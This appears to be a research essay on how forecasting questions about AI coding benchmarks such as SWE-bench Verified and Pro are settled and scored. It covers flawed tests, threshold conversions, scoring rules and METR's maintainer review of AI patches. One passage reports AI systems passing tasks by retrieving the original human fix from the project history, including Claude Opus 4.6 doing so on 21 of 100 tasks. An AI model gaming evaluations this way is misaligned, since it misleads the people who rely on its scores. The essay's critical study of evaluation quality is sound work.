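The forum post gives examples of how a broken test can raise or lower a score. One task comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. Users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass. Another task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. A function should return "true" when a value is not in a list, and the test gives it the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The project's own code contained a mistake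 at the time, so the test passes only if the function returns "false", and a system that writes the function correctly fails.

The low-coverage tests can't account for all 105 passes. By the engineers' count, they are the main problem in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with some other flaw. As on Verified, a system may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered or looked up the original fix. The standard Pro files include each project's full history, which sometimes contains the later human solution. Morph describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used this history on 21 of 100 tasks, and Artificial Analysis gave this kind of copying as its reason for dropping Pro.

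One could try to correct a score for both kinds of error. Let t be the share of tasks that a system really solves, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and a the share of incorrect solutions that they accept. Then

score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, reported that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a system that really solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, and a perfect system would score 76%. A real system has scored 80.3%, so the rates can't be the same for every system. They depend on how well a system guesses, what it remembers and whether it can read the project's history, so a resolver can't apply a fixed correction.

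### Moving an 85% threshold from Verified to Pro

Suppose a question asks when AI will reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and its resolver switches to the public set of Pro on the day of OpenAI's recommendation. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record on Verified with 80.9%, 4.1 points short of the threshold. On Pro, Anthropic's figure for the same model is 51.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists that figure and a score of 51.4% from the centre's own test. If the threshold stays at 85%, the gap grows to about 33 points.

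The resolver could instead convert the threshold, but would have to assume how scores on the two benchmarks rise together. The table applies four such assumptions to Opus 4.5's pair of scores. Its last column gives the first score from a developer that seems to have met each threshold, with dates from Morph and from AI Stats, an online list of results.

| Assumption | Threshold on Pro | First reached |
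|---|---|---|
| None (keep the number) | 85% | 22 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 (89.9%) |
| Same difference in points | 55.7% | By 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex (56.8%) |
| Same ratio of scores | 54.2% | By 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex (56.8%) |
| Same ratio of odds (tasks passed per task failed) | 58.8% | 7 April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview (77.8%) |
| Same ratio of failures | 62.0% | 7 April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview (77.8%) |

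Under either of the two lowest thresholds, the question would have resolved before the switch, even though no model had yet reached 85% on Verified. Under the unconverted threshold, it would have stayed open until late September. The last two rows give April, which is probably also the right answer to the original question, because Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified.

That agreement is partly luck, since Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier models that it passed any reasonable threshold. Later scores show that the relationship between Verified and Pro scores is unstable. Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 all score between 80.5% and 80.9% on Verified, but they score 51.6%, 54.2% and 59.0% on Pro. The gap between a model's two scores also shrinks as models improve, to 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15 for Claude Fable 5. Sonnet 5 is the best check on the table because its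 Verified score, 85.2%, is almost exactly the threshold. It scored 63.2% on Pro, so the last assumption came closest, but the resolver couldn't have known this in February.

A conversion also assumes that both scores come from comparable tests. On Scale's leaderboard, Opus 4.5 scores only 45.9% on the public set and 23.4% on the commercial set. Starting from the 45.9% figure lowers every converted threshold by four to six points. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in CAIS's standard scaffold, 54.7% when CAIS used OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and 57.7% in OpenAI's own report. Advice to switch to SWE-bench Pro is therefore incomplete unless it names the set and the source of the scores.

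The source needs checking too. AI Stats lists a Pro score of 57.7% for GPT-5 Pro on 7 August 2025, more than a month before the benchmark was published. According to a note, the site inferred the number from GPT-5.4's score. A resolver looking for the first score above 55.7% could easily have picked that date.

In Manifold's market on whether Claude Sonnet 5 would exceed 85% on SWE-bench Verified, switching to SWE-bench Pro without adjusting the threshold would have turned a narrow pass into a failure by 22 points. The market's creator refused to accept a different benchmark, a decision that looks better in hindsight than OpenAI's recommendation of Pro did at the time.

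### The market on Scale's leaderboard

A question written about SWE-bench Pro from the start needs no conversion. Manifold's market on the top Pro score by 1 January 2027 resolves to the range that contains the highest score on Scale's public leaderboard that day. The best score in a list of the leaders made in October 2025 was 43.6%.

The traders seem to have been forecasting something other than the top score on Scale's leaderboard. They gave a 44% chance to a score of 90–100%, 39% to 80–89% and only 3% to 60–69%, but the top entry is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 61.5%. Morph found the leaderboard unchanged from July to late October. Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were all missing from it. If Scale adds no higher score by the end of the year, the answer under the rules is 60–69%.

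Soon after GPT-5.4 came out in March, one trader wrote that the market was far too optimistic. GPT-5.4 had scored only about two points higher than GPT-5.2, and the trader asked how there could be a 78% chance of a further gain of at least 25 points within ten months. On developers' own scores, a gain of that size took less than seven months. In September Anthropic reported 89.9% for Opus 5.5, about 32 points above OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4. The trader may still prove right on Scale's leaderboard.

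Keeping Scale's leaderboard is the fairer way to settle the market, because the rules name it as the only source, it is still online, and anyone can read it before betting. Scale also tests models under more uniform conditions than developers do. The creator could still argue that the leaderboard has become obsolete and use developers' reports, as the market's title might suggest. The leaderboard result will largely depend on which models Scale tests, and readers who take it as the best performance of 2026 will be off by perhaps twenty or thirty points.

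Using developers' reports would raise another problem, because Opus 5.5's 89.9% falls between the market's two favourite ranges, one ending at 89% and the other starting at 90%. If the score came from a single run, Opus 5.5 solved 657 tasks, and solving one more would have raised the score to 90.0%.

A single submission could also decide the market. In September, somebody asked Scale not to publish a pending result of 570 out of 731 tasks, or 78%, which would have moved the answer to 70–79%. According to Morph, the submitter said the run was not a fair test because they had rewritten some patches after seeing them fail.

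On 22 September 2026 Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 checked public tasks and is now the default version when someone downloads the dataset. The market's wording would fit a leaderboard for either version. V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original, but OpenAI judged at least 200 of the original tasks to be broken, so more than a hundred of those remain in V2 unless Scale repaired the rest.

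If Scale published each model's score on both versions, a resolver could at least see how much the change affected the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) similarly asks that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### A successor clause written in advance

AI Digest's survey for 2026 has a question whose rules provide in advance for a replacement task set. Forecasters predict how many months the time horizon measured by METR will take to double. This horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability. The rules appear in the matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. If METR releases an updated set of tasks that is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty"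 for tasks of the same length, the question will be resolved using the new set.

Pro would not have qualified as a successor to Verified under such a clause, because it comes from a different organisation and, as Opus 4.5's scores show, is much harder. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes three newer benchmarks as strong contenders to replace the SWE-bench family, including Datacurve's DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis chose instead of Pro. The choice of successor can change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on Pro by 69.2% to 58.6% in the developers' reports, but loses to it on DeepSWE by 58% to 70%. The METR clause avoids this problem by accepting only an update from METR itself.

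Eli Lifland, who also made the resolution decisions for the 2025 survey, has the final say on whether a new set qualifies. Naming one person in advance makes a deadlock unlikely, but the rules don't specify how he should measure difficulty. He could, for example, run the same models on old and new tasks that take humans equally long and check whether the models' success rates are similar.

Equal length alone is not enough, because AI can handle much longer tasks of some kinds than of others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's set. Updating that set with many more tasks of this kind would make AI look far more capable, even if METR had timed the human experts perfectly.

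METR has already released one update, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The post puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's old estimate. The update is clearly a successor, but its difficulty is debatable. Removing tasks that were unfair to AI systems makes a set easier at a given length, as OpenAI's screening did when it turned SWE-bench into SWE-bench Verified.

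A uniform change in difficulty would not affect the answer to this question. The doubling time comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, using the models that set records over twelve months. If a new set made every model's horizon 1.5 times as long, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same.

Mixing old and new measurements can distort the doubling time. Suppose one model has a horizon of five hours and another, a year later, has 20, which is one doubling every six months. If METR measured only the second model on the new set and got 30 hours, the doubling time would appear to be 4.6 months, three ranges lower in the market. METR limited this distortion by recalculating older models' horizons, but the revision was uneven. One trader on Manifold noted that the revision had raised the figures for late 2025, which makes growth during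 2026 look slower.

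## How each settlement changes forecasters' scores

With the clause about METR's task set, forecasters know in advance what happens if the benchmark changes. Without such a clause, they have to guess what the resolver will do as well as what AI will do. Two people who agree completely about AI can then give different probabilities, and one will lose points for guessing wrong about the rules.

### Two scoring rules

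Scoring rules go back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability of YES, and x is 1 if the answer is YES and 0 if it is NO. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 after a YES and 0.36 after a NO, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

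The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the answer is YES and loses 2.3 if it is NO. Metaculus rescales the log score into a "Baseline score", on which a forecast of 50% gets 0 and certainty in the right answer would get 100. A forecast of 60% gets 26 after a YES and −32 after a NO.

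Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, shows why this holds for the Brier score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from uncertainty about the event, and no forecast can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting anything other than q. A simpler rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct answer, isn't proper. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely would expect to score 0.52 by honestly reporting 60% and 0.60 by claiming to be certain.

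### One view of AI, three honest forecasts

Suppose forecasters are predicting whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark by a deadline. One forecaster sees a 60% chance that a system reaches the score before the sponsor withdraws the benchmark, a 30% chance that the sponsor withdraws it first, and a 10% chance that neither happens by the deadline.

If a withdrawal counts as NO, the honest forecast is 60%. Carrying the last benchmark score forward has the same effect, because a score below the question's threshold at withdrawal stays below it.

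If a withdrawal annuls the question, 30 of every 100 such questions get no score. Of the 70 that do, 60 resolve YES, so the honest forecast is 60/70, or about 86%.

If the resolver switches to a successor, the forecast also depends on how hard the new threshold is to reach. If AI has an even chance of reaching it by the deadline, half of the 30% counts as YES, and the honest forecast is 75%.

| If the withdrawal comes first | Honest forecast | Expected Brier score |
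|---|---|---|
| The question resolves NO | 60% | 0.24 |
| The resolver uses a successor | 75% | 0.19 |
| The resolver annuls the question | 86% | 0.12 |

All three figures are based on the assumption that no one publishes scores on the old benchmark after its withdrawal, but other developers and testers may keep publishing them, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. If the resolver keeps the original benchmark and accepts these late scores, a forecaster who thinks there is a two-in-three chance of a late success should forecast 80%.

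The forecaster's view of AI is the same in every row of the table, but the expected Brier score is half as large when a withdrawal annuls the question as when it counts as NO. Annulment removes most of the cases that would have resolved NO, so the remaining questions are easier to predict. Average Brier scores from two platforms are therefore not fairly comparable if the platforms treat withdrawals differently.

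The rule can also affect who takes part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions, even if they know the exact probability. Someone with an average of 0.20 should skip every question with a probability between about 28% and 72%. That forecaster would skip the example question if a withdrawal counted as NO, but answer it under either of the other rules.

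### What a wrong guess about the rules costs

The next table shows how many Brier points each forecast loses on average if the resolver applies a different rule from the one the forecaster expected. Each figure is (p − q)², and the annulment column covers only questions that get a score.

| Forecast | Withdrawal counts as NO | Successor | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| 75% | 0.023 | 0 | 0.011 |
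| 86% | 0.066 | 0.011 | 0 |

A loss of 0.066 is enough to give an informed forecaster a worse expected score than someone who says 50% without any research. A forecaster who says 86% because they expect annulment, when a withdrawal actually counts as NO, has an expected Brier score of 0.306, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. On Metaculus' Baseline scale, the same forecaster's expected score is about −26 points, while an honest 60% would have earned about 3.

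The 75% forecast never loses more than 0.023, so a forecast in the middle is a reasonable hedge when the rules don't specify a settlement. The best hedge depends on how likely each settlement is. If all three are equally likely, using the successor adds 5 points to the chance of YES (half of a third of 30%), and annulment removes 10% of the cases. The honest forecast is then 65/90, or 72%.

Metaculus also gives each forecaster a Peer score, which is their average lead over the others in log score, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Suppose only two people forecast the example question. They agree about AI, but the first says 60% and the second, who expects Metaculus to annul the question if the benchmark is withdrawn, says 86%. If the sponsor withdraws the benchmark and Metaculus resolves the question NO, the first gets about +103 and the second −103. If AI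 reaches the threshold in time, the first gets −36 and the second +36. Neither result is evidence that one of them understands AI better.

If everyone makes the same wrong guess about the rules, Peer scores are unaffected. A forecaster competing for a prize may therefore benefit from betting on an unusual reading of the rules. Sempere and Lawsen argue more generally that a prize for the top few rewards standing out. They simulated five-question tournaments in which one player knew the true distributions and competed against 30 others. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them.

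Sempere and Lawsen also point out that competitors have little reason to share information. This applies to information about the rules too. In the comments on a Manifold poll, one user described traders who notice an ambiguity, say nothing, bet on the more profitable reading and demand a cancellation if the creator rules against them. Another user said that asking the creator often isn't profitable, because another trader may see the reply first and take the profit. In the Claude Sonnet 5 market, a trader did ask about a renamed benchmark, which helped the other traders.

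### Annulments and partial payments

Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions. It ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, so an annulment leaves every total unchanged, and forecasters get no points for their work on the question. Annulments are uncommon on short questions. Metaculus gave its professional forecasters 100 of the questions from a tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. All 100 had to resolve within the quarter, and Metaculus annulled four of them.

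Metaculus also annuls some questions by design. In a "conditional pair", forecasters give one probability for an event if some condition holds and another if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the condition held, Metaculus annuls the half whose condition wasn't met. A rule that annuls a benchmark question if the sponsor withdraws the benchmark has much the same effect. The question becomes whether AI will reach the threshold, given that the sponsor doesn't withdraw the benchmark first.

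This works only if the question can still resolve NO. Metaculus warns that a question is biased and gives forecasters bad incentives if its only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment. If the example question were also annulled when the deadline passed without a success, every scored case would be a YES, so everyone should forecast 100%. The N/A rule in Manifold's market on which year 95% will be reached is less harmful, because forecasters must still divide probability among the years.

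Annulment leads to the same 86% on Manifold. A trader who buys a YES share for 86 gets the 86 back if moderators cancel the market. If they don't, the share pays 100 in six cases out of seven, which is just enough to break even. Manifold also reverses profits from earlier sales, so a cancellation can push a trader's account below zero.

The Manifold user dreev, who wrote the poll *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, thinks creators should cancel markets only as a last resort, because traders do less research if they expect a cancellation and because cancelling can be a way to cheat. In dreev's example, someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on YES. When no aliens come, the creator starts a debate about whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials and suggests refunding everyone as the fairest solution. Anyone holding YES shares in a benchmark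 market has a similar motive to argue that the benchmark's withdrawal has made the question meaningless.

As a rule of thumb, dreev accepts cancellation if the problem was no more likely to arise under one outcome than under another. Questions on coding benchmarks may often not meet this condition. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified and then on SWE-bench Pro when the best scores on each were around 80%, so withdrawals seem more likely when AI is doing well. Dreev makes an exception for markets whose rules specify the cancellation in advance, since traders can then take it into account.

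Instead of cancelling a market, a creator on Manifold can resolve it to a percentage. If a withdrawal pays YES shares m and NO shares 1 − m, the fair price of YES in the example is

0.60 + 0.30m

With m at one half, this is 75%, the same as for a successor with an even chance. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has a 50–50 settlement of this kind. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* explains that it is for markets nobody can resolve objectively, and that disagreement between traders alone doesn't qualify.

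A creator can also set m to the market's own price, much as Manifold appears to have done when it closed its real-money market in February 2025. The fair price p then satisfies p = 0.60 + 0.30p, so it is 86%, the same as under annulment. Traders who sold early keep their profits, which they would lose in a cancellation. However, a wealthy trader can try to push the price up or down and then collect a payment based on it, as dreev notes for a similar case.

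### Early answers to date questions

Suppose a date question covers the ten years from 2025 to 2034. One forecaster makes a wide forecast, with 10% for each year. Another makes a narrow one, with 40% each for 2029 and 2030 and 2.5% for each of the other eight years.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the year the event happened. On a continuous scale, it uses the probability density at the event's date instead. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) describe both in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. For yearly steps, a version of the CRPS takes the forecast probability that the event has happened by the end of each year, compares it with 0 for years before the event and 1 from then on, and adds up the squared differences. A lower CRPS is better.

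| Year AI reaches the threshold | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −2.30 | −3.69 | 2.05 | 2.84 |
| 2028 | −2.30 | −3.69 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 2030 | −2.30 | −0.92 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

An early answer hurts the narrow forecast more under both scoring rules. Under the log score, the narrow forecaster does as badly if AI reaches the threshold in 2028 as in 2026, because only the 2.5% probability assigned to the correct year counts. The CRPS penalizes a near miss less, because most of the probability was close to the correct year.

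Metaculus uses the log score for date questions, but adds a small uniform density to every forecast to limit how low a score can go. The worst possible Baseline score on such a question is −230, and the best is 183. If the date falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if it answered a yes-or-no question about whether the date would fall there.

A narrow forecast can still score better than a wide one. If the narrow forecaster is right to put 80% on 2029 and 2030, the advantage averages 0.83 under the log score. Taggart and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulated product failures. A forecaster who knew only the overall pattern had an average CRPS of 1.37, while one who knew most of what determined each failure could make much narrower forecasts and scored 0.50. A third had the same detailed knowledge but expected the remaining time to failure to be half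 as long as it was, and scored 0.58. The third forecaster would have come first under the linear score, which isn't proper.

The settlement rule can also change which dates an honest forecaster should give. Suppose everyone knows that the sponsor will withdraw the benchmark at the end of 2029 and that Metaculus will annul the question if AI hasn't reached the threshold by then. The wide forecaster should put 20% on each year from 2025 to 2029 and nothing on later years. The median moves from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2027, although the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed.

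### Scores averaged over a question's life

Forecasters can revise their predictions while a question is open, so Metaculus calculates a score for every moment and takes the average. If a question resolves early, the score for the time between resolution and the scheduled closing date is zero, so users often wonder why they got so few points for being right.

Without the zeros, the score would not be proper. Sempere and Lawsen found this fault in Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that averaged scores only over the time until a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question resolves NO after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2 of 52 weeks if it doesn't, and the forecaster can forecast 0% for the other 50. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the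 best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks. In another example, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question's life and none after that, and the best opening forecast is 75%.

Threshold questions about benchmarks are prone to this problem because they can resolve YES on any day but usually can't resolve NO until the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen recommend weighting each day by the question's planned length, as Metaculus does.

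A question with a distant closing date gives forecasters very few points if it resolves early. Metaculus' question about 90% on SWE-bench Verified was due to close in 2061, and AI reached the threshold after less than 5% of the planned time. Even someone who had held the best possible forecast from the first day would get fewer than nine points out of 183. If the closing date had been the end of 2030, the same forecasts would have scored about six times as many points, other things being equal.

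Forecasters sometimes suggest moving the closing date back to just before the event, which removes the zeros. Metaculus allows this only if the outcome doesn't depend on when the event happens, and it ignores any question clause that breaks this rule. A question about reaching a benchmark threshold doesn't qualify, because reaching the threshold early makes the answer YES.

Even a proper score can reward dishonesty if forecasters are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider people who value points now more than points later. A YES brings their score sooner than a NO does, so they care more about being right in that case. In the example question with a withdrawal counting as NO, suppose that the forecaster values a score at the time of a YES 20% more than the same score at the deadline. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is then

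(0.60 × 1.2) / (0.60 × 1.2 + 0.40) = 64%

instead of 60%. For date questions, Hoga and Lehmann prove that impatience moves the best forecast towards earlier dates. They also studied forecasts from Metaculus and report strong evidence that real forecasters respond to this incentive. One forecaster on another platform, CSET-Foretell, admitted to the attitude openly. Sempere and Lawsen quote this person's comment on a question about antitrust lawsuits, which said that a YES would bring a lot of points and that a NO was probably five years away, by which time "I wouldn't care".

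A withdrawal can weaken or reverse this effect. If the question resolves NO as soon as the sponsor withdraws the benchmark, NO resolutions can also come early. Hoga and Lehmann note that the direction of the distortion is then no longer obvious.

### Why resolved questions look like early successes

People often judge forecasters only by the questions that have resolved so far, which is misleading when the questions ask when something will happen. Suppose 100 such questions each have the wide forecast from above, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. About 30 of the questions will have resolved by the end of 2027, all of them before the median forecast date, the end of 2029. Anyone who looked only at these 30 would conclude that forecasters had badly underestimated AI.

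Annulment can create the same impression permanently. Suppose forecasters give 60% on 100 copies of the yes-or-no example because they expect a withdrawal to count as NO, but the resolver annuls the 30 questions that end in withdrawal. That leaves 60 YES answers and 10 NO answers, so events that forecasters considered 60% likely will appear to have happened 86% of the time.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) lists several reviews of how well Metaculus predicted AI. A volunteer for Rethink Priorities did the earliest one in July 2021, collecting all 259 questions about AI on the site. Of the 41 that asked for a date, only seven had resolved. Six of those resolved earlier than forecasters expected, including five that resolved before the date by which forecasters had given a 25% chance of resolution.

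The reviewer saw that this could be a selection effect and went back to all 41 questions to see how many should have resolved by then:

| Forecast chance of resolving by July 2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

For the 11 questions with a chance of 25% or more, these forecasts imply between about six and eight or nine resolutions, but only four resolved. If anything, forecasters expected things to happen too soon, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggested. The evidence is weak, though. According to comments on Metaculus, one of the unresolved questions in the bottom row should perhaps have resolved already, which would bring that row to three resolutions out of five. The reviewer had no finer breakdown for the 30 unlikely questions, so the three resolutions among them could be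 more or fewer than forecasters expected.

The same review covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a certain date. Once the deadline has passed, these don't have the same selection problem, because failures count as well as successes. The median forecasts implied 17 or 18 successes, and there were 11. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the result is less surprising than that.

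Some of the failures had little to do with AI's abilities. In some cases nobody seemed to have tried to improve a score, and in another somebody had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required. Questions can also stay unresolved through neglect. The person who wrote many of them told the reviewer that up to 40 overdue questions would resolve within a few weeks, but eighteen months later this still hadn't happened.

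Prieto's own study covers a tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Forecasts on these questions showed no overall bias towards faster or slower progress, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on AI.

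The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. About 70% beat a flat distribution over the question's range, and their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about numbers and dates. The largest errors were not near misses caused by a last-minute result. Prieto is wary of reading too much into the pattern, partly because some of the measures had little to do with AI. For instance, the list of the world's top supercomputers mostly covers machines for scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

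The finding on benchmarks is harder to explain by selection than six early answers out of seven, because a question about the best score on a fixed date doesn't resolve sooner when the score is high. But somebody has to publish a score before the question can resolve. If developers abandoned some benchmarks and Metaculus couldn't resolve those questions, the 69 resolved questions would over-represent benchmarks on which people were still making progress. Prieto can't rule this out without answers to the other 42 questions, and the 2021 review likewise lacks answers to its 34 open date questions. Both studies also take the recorded answers as given, so they can't distinguish a poor forecast of AI from a poor guess about how Metaculus would interpret a rule.

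Scoring questions before they resolve would reduce the gap. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski and colleagues suggested comparing forecasts with a suitable stand-in for the outcome, and found this competitive with ordinary scoring when there are few questions. A well-informed crowd's forecast is an obvious stand-in, but a crowd can misread a benchmark question's rules as easily as an individual can.

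Taggart and colleagues score forecasts using only what has already happened. They choose one cut-off date for all questions and score only the part of each forecast before it. At the end of 2027, for example, an evaluator would add up the squared differences in the CRPS for 2025, 2026 and 2027 and ignore later years. If AI reached the threshold in 2026, the wide forecast scores 1.14 and the narrow one 1.76. If it hasn't reached the threshold yet, the wide forecast scores 0.14 and the narrow one 0.01. Open questions then count alongside resolved ones, and forecasters get credit for correctly expecting AI not to reach the threshold by then. The evaluator still needs to know whether AI had reached the threshold by the cut-off date, so the method doesn't work for a question on a benchmark that nobody runs any more.

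## What the answers told people who wanted to know about AI and software work

Most readers of a forecast question want to know what AI will be able to do and have no stake in the forecasters' scores. While a benchmark question is open, the forecast gives them an estimate of the benchmark score. When it resolves, they learn how surprising the answer was and how far to revise their expectations. Neither helps much unless that score is linked to something they care about, such as whether a company can hand its bug reports to an AI system.

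A common measure of surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability forecasters gave the actual outcome. An outcome with a 50% chance carries one bit, and one with a 10% chance carries 3.3. In Manifold's market on when AI would first reach 95% on SWE-bench Verified, traders gave 2026 a 41% chance in December 2025, so that answer would have carried 1.3 bits. By May they gave it 82%, so someone who had followed the price would learn only 0.3 bits from the same answer.

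### What readers keep under each settlement

An answer can come earlier than the closing date, earlier than forecasters expected, or both. Metaculus' question about AI reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified resolved some 35 years before its closing date, so it gives readers no more forecasts. The answer wasn't much of a surprise, because it came within months of the estimated date. The 2021 contest on the MATH benchmark ran for its full year, but its result shocked forecasters. When an answer comes long before forecasters expected it, readers lose the later forecasts but learn that their picture of AI progress was wrong.

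Annulling a question leaves no answer to compare with the forecasts. After AI Digest annulled its question on OpenAI's persuasion rating, nobody could learn from it whether the median forecast of 40% had been too high. An annulment rule can also mislead readers while the question is open. It raises the honest forecast, from 60% to 86% in the earlier example, so a reader who overlooks the rule will think success more likely than the forecaster does.

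If the resolver uses a successor benchmark, the answer may still measure the ability readers care about, but they can no longer compare it directly with older forecasts. Something similar happened with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that was also in the survey. The median forecast was 60% and the final answer was 72.6%. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Forecasters may have underestimated AI, or the new tasks may have been easier, but the answer is still evidence of how well AI can use a computer.

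Forecasting an index instead of a single test can limit this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores from dozens of benchmarks on a common scale, so it can continue when one of them saturates. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses Epoch AI's latest official figures even if the method changes. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones or declare the question ambiguous. But the units are abstract, and few people outside the field know what an AI system with a score of 169 can do at work.

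### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

The best evidence on what SWE-bench Verified scores mean for real software comes from a study METR published in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and account for 95 of its 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches much as they would ordinary contributions, accepting each one or requesting changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

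Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment for noise, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected six in ten of the patches that passed, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR puts this share at "roughly half".

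Some of these rejections were about style, but other patches did not fix the reported problem or broke code elsewhere in the project. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI had just found dozens of Verified tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. In METR's own small check, however, this had happened on only one of 27 issues. Maintainers may also have recognised human patches from their own projects and approved them for that reason, which would make the 68% too high and the adjustment too small. On the other hand, METR had them overlook missing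 tests, which projects normally expect contributors to write.

METR warns against treating the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems with code quality. It also considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as the share of real issues that a model can resolve.

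METR found weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, but it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had set records. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argued that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out each model in turn and predicted that model's acceptance rate from the others. The average squared error was 0.0100 with a flat line and 0.0129 with a rising one. But with only five models, a real improvement could easily fail this test, because leaving out the first or last model can change the slope a lot. The post also concedes that nobody had measured newer models as carefully.

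By November 2026, at least one maintainer had seen AI fixes clearly improve. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes have gone in the past year from plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one person's experience, and the people who send him patches may have checked them first.

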